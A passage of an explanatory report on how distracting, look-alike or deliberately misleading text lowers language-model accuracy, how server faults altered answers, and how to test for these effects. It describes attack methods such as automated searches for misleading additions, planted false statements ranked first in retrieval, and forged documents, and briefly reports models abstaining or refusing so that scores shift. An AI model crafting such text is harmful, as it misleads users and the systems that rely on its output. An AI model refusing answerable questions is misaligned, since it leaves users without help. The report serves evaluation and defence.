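Text can also do harm without suggesting a rival answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that statements from unrelated fields, or even random tokens, lowered accuracy. The effect can be small. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in all but one of the models. Related text sometimes helps. For example, a sentence about the language of Russia made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to complete a sentence about the language of Argentina with "Spanish"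 instead of "love" or "football".

### CatAttack

An attacker can test many additions and keep the ones that work. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) automated this search in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* with a method called CatAttack, again on short maths problems. They started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve and found additions that made it fail on 574. Of these, 114 also misled DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model.

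The researchers then checked the altered problems by hand. Only about 60% had kept their original meaning, and R1 was wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 clearly successful attacks out of 1,618 problems, or about 3%.

From these, they chose three short additions that they could attach to any problem and tested them on 225 new problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. A problem counted as a failure if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer, so this threefold increase overstates the effect of any one addition. Individually, the additions multiplied the error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of error on each attempt and the errors are independent, three attempts at the unaltered problem would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. Errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so the real figure is probably lower, but part of the increase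 may come from having three chances to fail.

The study also has no comparison with ordinary sentences of the same length, so it doesn't show that the additions its search found do more harm than random remarks. The addition that worked best on R1 hinted at a wrong answer, so it was not really irrelevant. R1's responses were also more than twice their original length in 16.2% of the altered cases, so an addition can make some answers wrong and make others take more computation.

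### Look-alike passages in long inputs

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested longer inputs, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each input had one passage with the answer, and the rest was one of three kinds of text: a few simple sentences repeated, random Wikipedia passages, or look-alikes. The look-alikes were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had matched to the question but that did not contain the answer. A retrieval system might return such passages by mistake, but no attacker chose them. The table shows accuracy in percent on two sets of questions, one of which, HotpotQA, requires combining several facts.

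| Model and questions | 4,000 tokens: repeated filler | 4,000: random passages | 4,000: look-alikes | 128,000 tokens: repeated filler | 128,000: random passages | 128,000: look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 89.0 | 88.5 | 82.5 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 86.5 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 84.5 | 78.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
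| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 75.5 | 71.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 24.5 | 18.5 |

Look-alikes did more harm than repeated filler in every row and at both lengths. The difference between look-alikes and random passages is less consistent. On HotpotQA at 128,000 tokens, random passages harmed Llama's answers almost as much as look-alikes did. Each figure comes from 200 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

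A fairly small share of look-alikes can cause much of the drop in score. On Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, Llama lost 14.5 points when look-alikes replaced a tenth of the filler and 25 when they replaced all of it. Gao and colleagues explain this by measuring attention in the heads that retrieve information. Attention scores for look-alikes were 2 to 3 points below those for the right passage, while scores for filler were 7 to 10 points below. At the average gap between look-alikes and filler, one look-alike token has as much weight as about 340 tokens of filler.

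The effect of the first few look-alikes depends on what else is in the input. On TriviaQA, another set of questions, replacing 1% of the filler (about ten passages) with look-alikes cut Qwen's accuracy from 81.0% to 63.0%. When the rest of the input was random Wikipedia passages, the same change cut it only from 42.5% to 39.0%. Real documents are more like the random passages, so an attacker may gain less from a few look-alikes than the result with filler suggests.

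Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested larger models on 11 sets of tasks, adding a random document, an unrelated chat history or a look-alike that another model had written for the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean score, which gives low scores extra weight, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with chat histories and 48.0 with look-alikes. Its ordinary average fell less steeply, from 80.2 without additions to 57.0 with look-alikes. The three kinds of addition probably differed in length, so this comparison separates the effects of length and content less well than the one by Gao and colleagues.

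Lee and colleagues also turned the models into agents with tools such as search and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean inputs but worse when the researchers added distractors. Lee and colleagues attribute this to agents trusting tool results too much and carrying early mistakes into later steps. If so, an attacker who can influence one search result may affect later steps as well as the one that uses it.

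### False statements

Models overcome competing text more easily than contradictory text when the right passage is nearby. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 959 multiple-choice questions, some of which asked for a US state's minimum wage on a certain date. For a question about 2015, the competing statement might give the true figure for 2016, while the contradictory statement gave that figure for 2015. Both pointed to the same wrong answer. The researchers constructed the statements from databases and existing documents, and each input contained only a question, its options and one or two brief statements.

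The researchers tested six open models, with reasoning turned off where available, on questions each model had answered correctly without added text. When shown only the competing statement, models switched to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. When shown only the contradictory statement, they did so in 75.4%. Adding the correct statement lowered these rates to 0.9% and 21.0%.

The models gave the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when the false statement came first, compared with 3.9% when the correct statement came first. Some retrieval systems put the closest match at the top, so an attacker who imitates the wording of likely questions could also get the false statement placed first.

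In a separate test, models correctly judged that some competing statements were about the wrong date, place or person, but still gave the wrong answer to 20.3% of those questions. Telling the models to use only applicable information roughly halved the errors from competing statements, mainly because they declined to answer more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy when the correct statement was present.

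The models in this study had at most 32 billion parameters, and more capable models with reasoning switched on may be more resistant. Models are also often right to follow a document that contradicts their memory, since documents can be newer than the training data.

### Does hostile text merely exploit length degradation?

If hostile text spoiled answers only by adding length, it would be harmless in short inputs and do no more damage than ordinary text of the same length. Experiments contradict both predictions. The text that Shi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues added spoiled answers even in inputs of a few sentences. In *MisleadQA*, the correct and the false statement differed only in the answer they gave, so they were almost equally long. Models kept the right answer in over 99% of cases when given the correct statement, but switched to the wrong answer in about three quarters of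 cases when given the false one.

Content also matters in longer inputs. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and asked for a fact from one of them. They compared four types of constructed distractor and kept the total length nearly constant. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when the distractors were unrelated filler. When the distractors had the same format as the right record but were about other people or things, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Similar names did less harm than a similar format, and Claude answered every question correctly when the distractors shared a surname with the person in the question.

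Length makes competing text more harmful. In the table above, the gap between filler and look-alikes on Natural Questions grew from 6.5 to 25 points for Llama and from 10.5 to 35.5 for Qwen. Gao and colleagues also removed text from 131,000-token inputs that were mostly look-alikes or mostly random passages. As the inputs shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount whichever kind they removed. Removing look-alikes was clearly better only when almost none were left, so a filter that catches most of them may help mainly by shortening the input.

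Ghaffari and colleagues give a mathematical reason why competing text interferes more in longer inputs. If the attention scores of irrelevant items follow a bell curve, the highest of them, which competes most with the right item, rises slowly as the number of items grows. It is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average among 1,000 items and about 4.9 among a million. The right item must therefore score further above the average in a longer input. The argument assumes the scores are independent, which is unrealistic for connected text.

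On this model, adding ordinary text is an inefficient way to attack. A thousand times as much of it raises the strongest competitor by less than two standard deviations, and an attacker may achieve the same with one passage that closely matches the question. It is still uncertain how much harm such a passage can do in a long input, because none of these experiments put additions found by automated search into long inputs and compared them with equally long ordinary text.

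Models that handle long inputs better should be harder to mislead with text that buries the right answer or competes with it, because the right answer is still there to find. That ability may not help against the forged amendment, because a model that reads both documents perfectly still has to decide which one to believe, and it may not be able to tell from the text alone. The manager would need to know who added the amendment, when they added it, and whether the landlord signed it.

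## Whether a busy or faulty server changes the answers

Heavy traffic normally makes a model's answers late or unavailable without changing their content. Many users suspect that a busy service can also confuse the model, as an overlong input or planted misleading text can. Traffic can affect the content in a few ways, and the serious cases on record involved software faults.

### What an overloaded server does

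When a server receives more requests than it can handle, it makes some of them wait. If the queue gets too long, the server rejects new requests with an error message. Requests already in progress slow down, and some stop before the answer is complete.

Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, a 2026 post about running open models for many customers, gives speeds for Kimi K2.6 as load increases. The last column shows the total divided by the number of requests.

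| Requests at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 | 137 |
| 8 | 731 | 91 |
| 16 | 1,106 | 69 |
| 32 | 1,558 | 49 |

At 32 requests, the memory for the KV cache was full and the server could not admit a 33rd. Each user was getting text at about a third of the original speed.

None of this alters the model, because training sets its parameters and a server only reads them while answering requests. Each request has its own list of tokens and its own KV cache, and attention compares tokens only within one request. If the property manager asks about her lease on a busy afternoon, the model receives the same 200 pages as it would at night.

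A reply that breaks off can mislead the user. If the connection fails after "The landlord pays for flood damage" and before "unless", the user is left with a wrong answer, although the model was writing a correct one. With agents, a search tool that times out may also return an error message, which becomes part of the agent's input.

Users usually notice when a service fails. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of September 3, 2026 (Walker, *Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026). On June 17, 2024, most ChatGPT requests failed at one point, and a bug gave some users empty replies (OpenAI, 2024).

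### Do answers get worse at busy times?

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open models, found that requests were lowest around 6 to 8 a.m. and peaked around 3 to 4 p.m. If load made answers worse, answer quality should also follow a daily cycle.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, 6,930 times in all. The average score was 0.632 out of 1. They averaged the scores in each group of ten and searched the results for regular cycles. Six stood out, with periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variation and could move the score by 0.139 between its lowest and highest points.

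This evidence is weaker than it seems. The analysis covered nearly 90 cycle lengths, each with a 5% chance of standing out in pure noise, so we would expect about four to stand out by chance. None of the six that did was 24 hours long. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this to a daily rhythm that changes over the week, which should produce cycles of about 21 and 28 hours, but they found cycles of 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

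A rhythm in the model's performance could also account for little of the total variation. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a standard deviation of about 0.082 even if the model's performance never changes. The actual value for the averages, calculated from the paper's figures, was about 0.083.

Tschisgale and Wulff did not measure server load, and they say their results do not establish a cause. They suggest repeating the test on a privately run model, where a rhythm caused by shared load should weaken or disappear.

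In a smaller test, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran the same task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because traffic was lower, but the average results of the successful runs were fairly stable. Five days are too few to rule out a small effect.

### How batch size changes rounding

Load can change an answer through rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds two 4s to 1,000. If it adds them one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 both times. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010.

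Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains how traffic can change the order in which a server adds numbers. A model's calculations contain many long sums. When a batch of requests is large, each core of the chip can compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, the software may split a sum among several cores to keep them all busy, then combine the partial results. Traffic determines the batch size, so the same question can produce slightly different numbers at different times.

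These differences usually have no visible effect because one token is clearly the most likely. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which rules out random choices. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City", which is also correct. When the lab switched to calculation routines that add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

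These rounding differences should not make answers worse at busy times in particular. Large and small batches round differently, but neither is the correct version. An individual answer can still change from right to wrong. If two answers about who pays for the flooded basement are almost equally likely, the manager could get a different one each time she asks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Someone who tries a question once at noon and once at midnight could easily mistake this variation for an effect of traffic.

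Fixing the random seed does not remove the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls the random choice among tokens, while the rounding depends on which other requests share the server.

Operators can prevent the variation, but doing so slows the server. In the lab's own test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the consistent routines. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one user needed repeatable output, but the whole batch had to use the slower routines and ran at about 415 tokens a second instead of 931. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly reserve repeatable output for debugging. *CoRun* (2026), from August, reports that the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, can still give batch-dependent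 answers. Its remedy, which has less overhead, is to pad the batch during decoding so that the server always works with the same batch size.

### Smaller models and less reasoning

A provider short of capacity could send some requests to a smaller model, compress the model it uses, or make it reason less. Users often suspect this, but documented cases are rare. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* stated that the company never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but none of the company accounts below attributes a decline to a hidden switch to a smaller model.

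On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium, though the stated reason was not server load. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits at medium effort. Anthropic announced the change inside the program, but users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

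Cloudflare openly uses compression to fit more requests into memory. It stores the KV cache of Kimi K2.6 with 8 bits per number instead of 16 during decoding, and the parameters of another model, GLM 5.2, with 4 bits instead of 8. Scores on its tests changed by about one point at most. Most of those tests use short questions, so they are little evidence of how compression affects answers about a 200-page lease. The compression is also part of the normal setup, so it would not explain why answers seem worse in the afternoon.

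### ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with invented words and incomplete sentences. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reported that this went on into the next day.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the gibberish to an update meant to improve the product. The update introduced a bug in the step where the model picks the numbers that represent tokens. The model chose slightly wrong numbers, so the words no longer made sense together. This happened because some calculation routines gave incorrect results on certain chip configurations. OpenAI did not say what share of requests was affected.

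OpenAI began investigating after reports of strange answers. Seven minutes after its first public notice, it announced that it had identified the problem, and ChatGPT was working normally about seven and a half hours after that notice. People could see that something was wrong without a careful test, which probably sped up OpenAI's response.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic took much longer to find the faults behind its 2025 incident because most of the affected answers looked normal. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate bugs.

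| Fault | Began | Effect | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Worse answers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong server settings | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Not published |
| Bug in the software that picks tokens | Late August | The most likely token sometimes dropped out | Not published |

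The first bug sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a context window of a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

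Anthropic did not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests. Some methods of extending the context window make nearby tokens harder to tell apart, which could explain the worse answers, but it is uncertain whether Anthropic used one of these methods.

The third bug provides some support for the belief that traffic affects answers. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method sometimes gave completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. Traffic helps determine batch size, so it could affect whether a user ran into the bug. The bug also came and went with unrelated changes, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

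Anthropic's quality tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints surged on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's change in traffic distribution.

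### Later incidents

OpenAI found a similar fault in Codex, its coding agent, which sometimes switched languages in the middle of a sentence. Tibo's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) attributes this to a bug in software that restricts which tokens the model can choose. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. It had improved its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the machine that produced the answer.

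The strongest evidence that a busy server can produce gibberish comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to a news summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users of its GLM-5 models reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters in complex coding tasks. Engineers could not reproduce the problem in standard tests. It appeared only when they simulated real traffic and raised the load, and then in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

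The main cause was a mistake in managing memory. Zhipu runs prefill and decoding separately. When a request ended early, the decoding side could give its cache memory to a new request while the prefill side was still writing to that memory, so the new request's cache contained data from the old one. A second bug let the model read cached data before it had finished loading. Both bugs appeared under high load, and the fix was to make each stage wait for the other. According to the summary, errors fell from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. Both rates are far below those in the simulation, perhaps because normal traffic was lighter.

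Zhipu also found a way to detect bad output while the model was writing. Its servers use speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The main model accepted unusually few drafted tokens when the text was garbled and unusually many when it was repetitive, so the server now stops the answer in either case. Cloudflare instead tags each section of the cache and stops a request if the tags do not match. These checks reduced speed by less than 1% in its tests.

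Another Claude Code bug in 2026 produced symptoms that look like length degradation. On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The deletion should have happened once, but the bug repeated it at every later turn. The model kept working without its record of why it had made earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

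The changed history also no longer matched what the service had cached, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner. The bug therefore caused both poor answers and high resource use without an attacker. The company took more than a week to find the cause, partly because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle and two unrelated experiments hid the problem from its staff.

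### Gibberish on a short input

If a service that normally works well suddenly answers a short, ordinary question with gibberish, the most likely cause is a fault in the service. Length alone produces gibberish mainly when the input exceeds the length the model was trained on, and a short question does not. An attacker would have to get hostile text into the input, and the attacks on answer quality described earlier mostly produced fluent wrong answers. But the faults in ChatGPT, Claude and Codex put invented words or stray foreign text into answers to ordinary requests.

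There are exceptions. People who run their own models can get nonsense by setting the temperature too high, and some models produced random text on Chroma's copying task at only a few hundred words. The user may also see only part of the input, so the operator should check all of it before ruling out length or hostile text.

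## Tests that separate length, hostile text and resource exhaustion

An operator can measure how length, hostile text and heavy load affect a service by running the same tasks under different conditions. The length test compares short inputs with long ones. The worst-case test keeps the length fixed and compares ordinary text with hostile text. The load test measures how many resources each request uses and how long it makes other users wait. All three can give misleading results if the tester accidentally changes two things at once.

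### The length test

Testers need tasks with known answers, such as questions about lease clauses they have read themselves. Each task gets a short version, with only the relevant text and the question, and a long version with neutral filler added. Then

length effect = accuracy(short) − accuracy(long, neutral)

*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) uses this design, adding irrelevant text while keeping the evidence and difficulty constant. Ghaffari and colleagues define the same quantity but call it "context poisoning", although it does not require an attacker.

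Filler is neutral if it neither answers the question nor resembles the answer, but its type may still matter. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of long-input reasoning about networks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88% when the added text was essays and 72% when it was computer code. No two types of text differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, but the possible gap is a good reason to run the length test with two kinds of filler. Du and colleagues used whitespace, which distracts very little but rarely fills pages of a user's prompt.

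Testers should count filler in tokens, using the tokenizer of the model under test, because two texts with the same number of words can have very different token counts. They should place the relevant text at the beginning, middle and end of the input equally often, and set the output limit high enough for the model to finish. They should also check the number of input tokens the service reports, because a lower number than expected may mean that an application removed part of the text.

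Some testers start with long inputs and shorten them by cutting out the middle, which can delete the answer. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) compares two ways of cutting the same inputs to a quarter of their length. On one benchmark, BABILong, which scatters the needed facts through text from novels, cutting out the middle lowered GPT-5.5's score from 92.1% to 30.8%, and all the facts survived in only 0.8% of the inputs. When only filler was removed, the score went from 93.3% to 95.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 33.3% to 15.8% with the first method and rose from 32.5% to 42.9% with the second. A tester who used only the first method would have concluded that both models do better with longer inputs.

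The gains from removing filler probably understate the effect of length, because half of the BABILong inputs had about 7,000 tokens or fewer, and a quarter of them came from a version with no filler to remove.

*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) argues that cutting or padding texts distorts the results, so it compares texts at their natural lengths. Its short texts come from SQuAD and average 1,000 tokens, while its long ones come from NarrativeQA and average 95,000. The two datasets also contain different questions, so a model may do worse on NarrativeQA because the questions are harder rather than because the texts are longer.

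### An invented example with 200 tasks

Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks at both lengths. It gets 184 right (92%) with short inputs and 162 right (81%) with long neutral ones, so the length effect is 11 percentage points. The table shows how the results changed on individual tasks. All the figures are invented.

| | Right when long | Wrong when long |
|---|---|---|
| Right when short | 154 | 30 |
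| Wrong when short | 8 | 8 |

The model lost 30 tasks and gained 8. McNemar's test uses only these 38 tasks, because the others turned out the same at both lengths. If length made no difference, losses and gains should be about equally common. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the formula in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 8)² / 38 ≈ 12.7

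A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of 12.7 or more would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. The test therefore shows that length has an effect, but the size of that effect is known only roughly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 17 points.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a more cautious version of the formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This gives 11.6, which leads to the same conclusion. The choice can matter in close cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two models and reports a p-value of 0.049 by the usual approximation and 0.054 by an exact calculation. Testers should therefore choose the version before they see the results.

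In *GraphNIAH*, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000. The difference was not significant under Fisher's exact test, but this leaves open whether length affected the model. The test treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If the questions were the same at both lengths, a paired test might have detected a drop that Fisher's test missed.

Some of the 38 changes in the invented example may be unrelated to length, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise that comes from testing a limited set of questions. Pairing mainly reduces the second kind. Testers can measure the first kind by running the short inputs twice. If about 8 tasks change from wrong to right between identical runs, the 8 gains in the table are probably noise.

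Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of this randomness, but Arjmandi could not do this with Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Testers can instead run each task several times at each length and compare its average scores. McNemar's test works only for right-or-wrong results, so the averages need a different paired test. Arjmandi used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the size of each change into account.

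### Did the model read the document?

A model may answer correctly without using the document. If the question is about a famous novel, the model may have learned the answer in training, so filler has little effect on its accuracy. This makes the effect of length look smaller than it is. The model cannot have memorised a private lease, but it may guess correctly from what leases usually say.

To check whether a model is using the document or answering from memory, testers can change a fact in the document. If a lease says the tenant must report a leak within 14 days, they can change the number to 23. They should also ask the question without the document to see what the model answers from memory.

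| Answer about the altered document | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| 23 days | The model read the clause |
| 14 days | The model recalled or guessed the original, or distrusted the change |
| Another number | The model misread the clause or invented an answer |
| No answer | The model did not find the clause or was unsure whether to trust it |

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used altered facts to test when models rely on a document over their own knowledge. For each of 3,629 questions about news events, a model wrote three passages of similar length, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a false answer, and one that did not contain the answer. The researchers also asked each question without a passage.

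They then compared two instructions. The first was to use both the passage and the model's own knowledge, and to settle conflicts with the answer the model believed. The second was to check the passage's reliability, then answer from it or abstain. The table shows the percentage of cases in which three of the models gave the false answer after reading the false passage. The recent events happened after the models' training cutoffs.

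| Model | Older events, own knowledge allowed | Older events, passage first | Recent events, own knowledge allowed | Recent events, passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |

When o4-mini could use its own knowledge, it gave the false answer for only a third of the older events. It followed the same passages 87% of the time under the other instruction, so in many of the remaining cases it had read the false statement and rejected it. To find out whether a model read the document, a tester should therefore change facts the model is unlikely to know and tell it to answer only from the document.

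The scoring also depends on the purpose of the test. Lai and Huang wanted to know whether false passages mislead models, so they counted the false answer as an error. In a test of whether the model reads the passage, the same answer would be correct. Their test used one passage at a time, so testers who want to measure length degradation would have to put the altered passage into both a short and a long input. If the model gives the false answer for the short input and the original answer for the long one, it probably answered the long one from memory.

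### Scoring abstentions

Accuracy alone does not show whether the 30 lost tasks in the hypothetical example were made-up answers or cases where the model said it could not find the answer. Lai and Huang sorted replies into correct answers, planted false answers, other errors, and abstentions.

In these tests, with passages that supported the right answer, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5% when the instruction was changed to tell it to check the passage first. Of the correct answers it lost, 97.5% became abstentions. GPT-5.1 had become more reluctant to answer, which accuracy alone would not have distinguished from misreading the passage.

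Refusals can make a harder task look easier. In one test by Jain and Velingker, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find any run of words in a long list that met certain conditions. It scored 87%, and all the other replies were refusals. When the model was given the harder task of finding all such runs, its score rose to 99%, though there was still only one to find. Jain and Velingker attribute the difference to the refusals in the first version.

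Leaving abstentions out of the score causes the opposite problem, because a model can raise its score by declining hard questions. A model that gets 150 of 200 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 is right on 75% of all questions but 94% of those it answered. Testers should report the number of right, wrong and declined answers. They should also include trap questions like Roig's, so that a model that always gives an answer loses points.

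### The worst-case test

The length test measures average-case robustness, which is how often a model is right when the surrounding text is ordinary. Worst-case robustness is how often it is right no matter what text an attacker adds, within stated limits.

Models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in the worst case. Suppose two models are tested on many tasks, with 20 versions of each, and both get 90% of answers right. One makes its errors at random, while the other always fails on the same tenth of the tasks. The first model gets all 20 versions right on about 12% of tasks (0.9^20), and the second on 90%. An attacker who can try 20 texts would usually find one that makes the first model fail.

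The tester has to state what the attacker can do. For example, the tenant may add up to 5,000 tokens to the shared folder but may not edit the lease, and may try 20 different texts. The limits should also say whether the tenant sees the model's answers and whether the text may contain false statements. To keep the length fixed, the hostile text replaces an equal number of tokens of filler. Then

adversarial gap = accuracy(long, neutral) − accuracy(long, hostile)

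with both accuracies scored over the same number of variants.

The hostile text must also leave the correct answer unchanged, and people should check that it does. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a model rewrote short maths problems until another model got them wrong. Human annotators accepted 117 of 120 examples as valid. A test with a forged amendment is fair only if the input contains something that exposes the forgery, such as a missing signature.

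### A fair comparison over 20 variants

In the invented example, the tester writes 20 hostile variants of each task and counts a task as solved only if the model gets all 20 right. The model solves 96 tasks, or 48%, which looks like a gap of 33 points from the 81% for long neutral inputs.

But as in the CatAttack study, the model had more chances to fail in the hostile condition, here 20 instead of one. With 20 neutral variants of each task and the same rule, it solves 132 tasks, or 66%. The fair gap is therefore 18 points, and the other 15 come from the extra chances to fail.

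| Long inputs | Average over 20 variants | All 20 variants right |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 81% | 66% |
| Hostile text | 72% | 48% |
| Gap | 9 points | 18 points |

The average for hostile text is also invented. It illustrates how an average-case score can understate the gap by half, because a task still counts as 95% correct when one hostile variant succeeds.

McNemar's test also works here, with one result for each task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies it this way to tasks that an agent completes in every run. If a model passes all the neutral variants but not all the hostile ones on 42 tasks, and all the hostile variants but not all the neutral ones on 6, χ² is (42 − 6)²/(42 + 6), or 27.

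Hou and colleagues ran a similar control, using problems that each model had already solved. On one set, the rewritten versions made an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fail on 61.7% of the problems. When the model was given the original problems the same number of times, it failed at least once on 39.3%, so the rewriting added about 22 percentage points. This comparison may still be imperfect, because the repeated attempts used a temperature of 0.6, while the rewriting figure is identical to one from an experiment at temperature zero.

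They also retested the model five times on each rewritten problem it had got wrong. It got 54.4% of these attempts right, so many of the variants did not reliably cause errors. Testers overstate the harm if they pick the variants that happened to cause errors and report those same errors as the result. They should choose the variants in one set of attempts and score them in another.

Harmless changes to a prompt can also affect accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) varied the wording, order or framing of prompts given to small models and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. On ARC-Challenge science questions, the gap was 17.6 points for one Gemma model and 37.0 for another. The neutral variants in a test should therefore differ from one another about as much as the hostile ones do. Otherwise the tester may blame the attacker for errors that any change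 of wording would cause.

A score over many attempts also requires enough runs. The usual measure, pass^k, is the estimated chance that *k* attempts all succeed. With *c* successes in *n* runs, it is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. With 9 successes it would be 20%, and with 10 it would be 100%. One more success changes the estimate enormously, so ten runs of a single task say little about its reliability. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row would be about 17%. Averaging over many tasks makes the estimate more stable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only first-attempt success, often from a single run.

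### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of hostile texts can show that a model is vulnerable but can't prove that it is safe, because a real attacker may read the model's answers and revise the text. The worst-case test should therefore include an attacker who can revise the text in this way, with a stated number of attempts.

A claim that a model resists attack means little without the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. Hou and colleagues normally allowed up to 15 rewrites of each problem, and Llama 3 8B failed on 64% of the problems. With up to 50 rewrites, it failed on 88%. A filter may also look better than it is if the tester reuses texts that an attacker developed without it.

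For each task, the tester should try as many neutral texts as the attacker tried hostile ones, then rerun the text from each group that did the most harm. The difference between the two sets of reruns measures how much the attacker gained from choosing the content.

### The load test

The load test can use the same short, long neutral and long hostile inputs. For each request, the tester records input and output tokens, including any reasoning, as well as processing time, memory use and price. Two further measures describe the damage, the amplification factor for output tokens and the delay to other users:

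output amplification = output tokens with hostile text / output tokens with neutral text, for the same task

bystander delay = other users' wait with the test requests − their wait with the same number of ordinary requests

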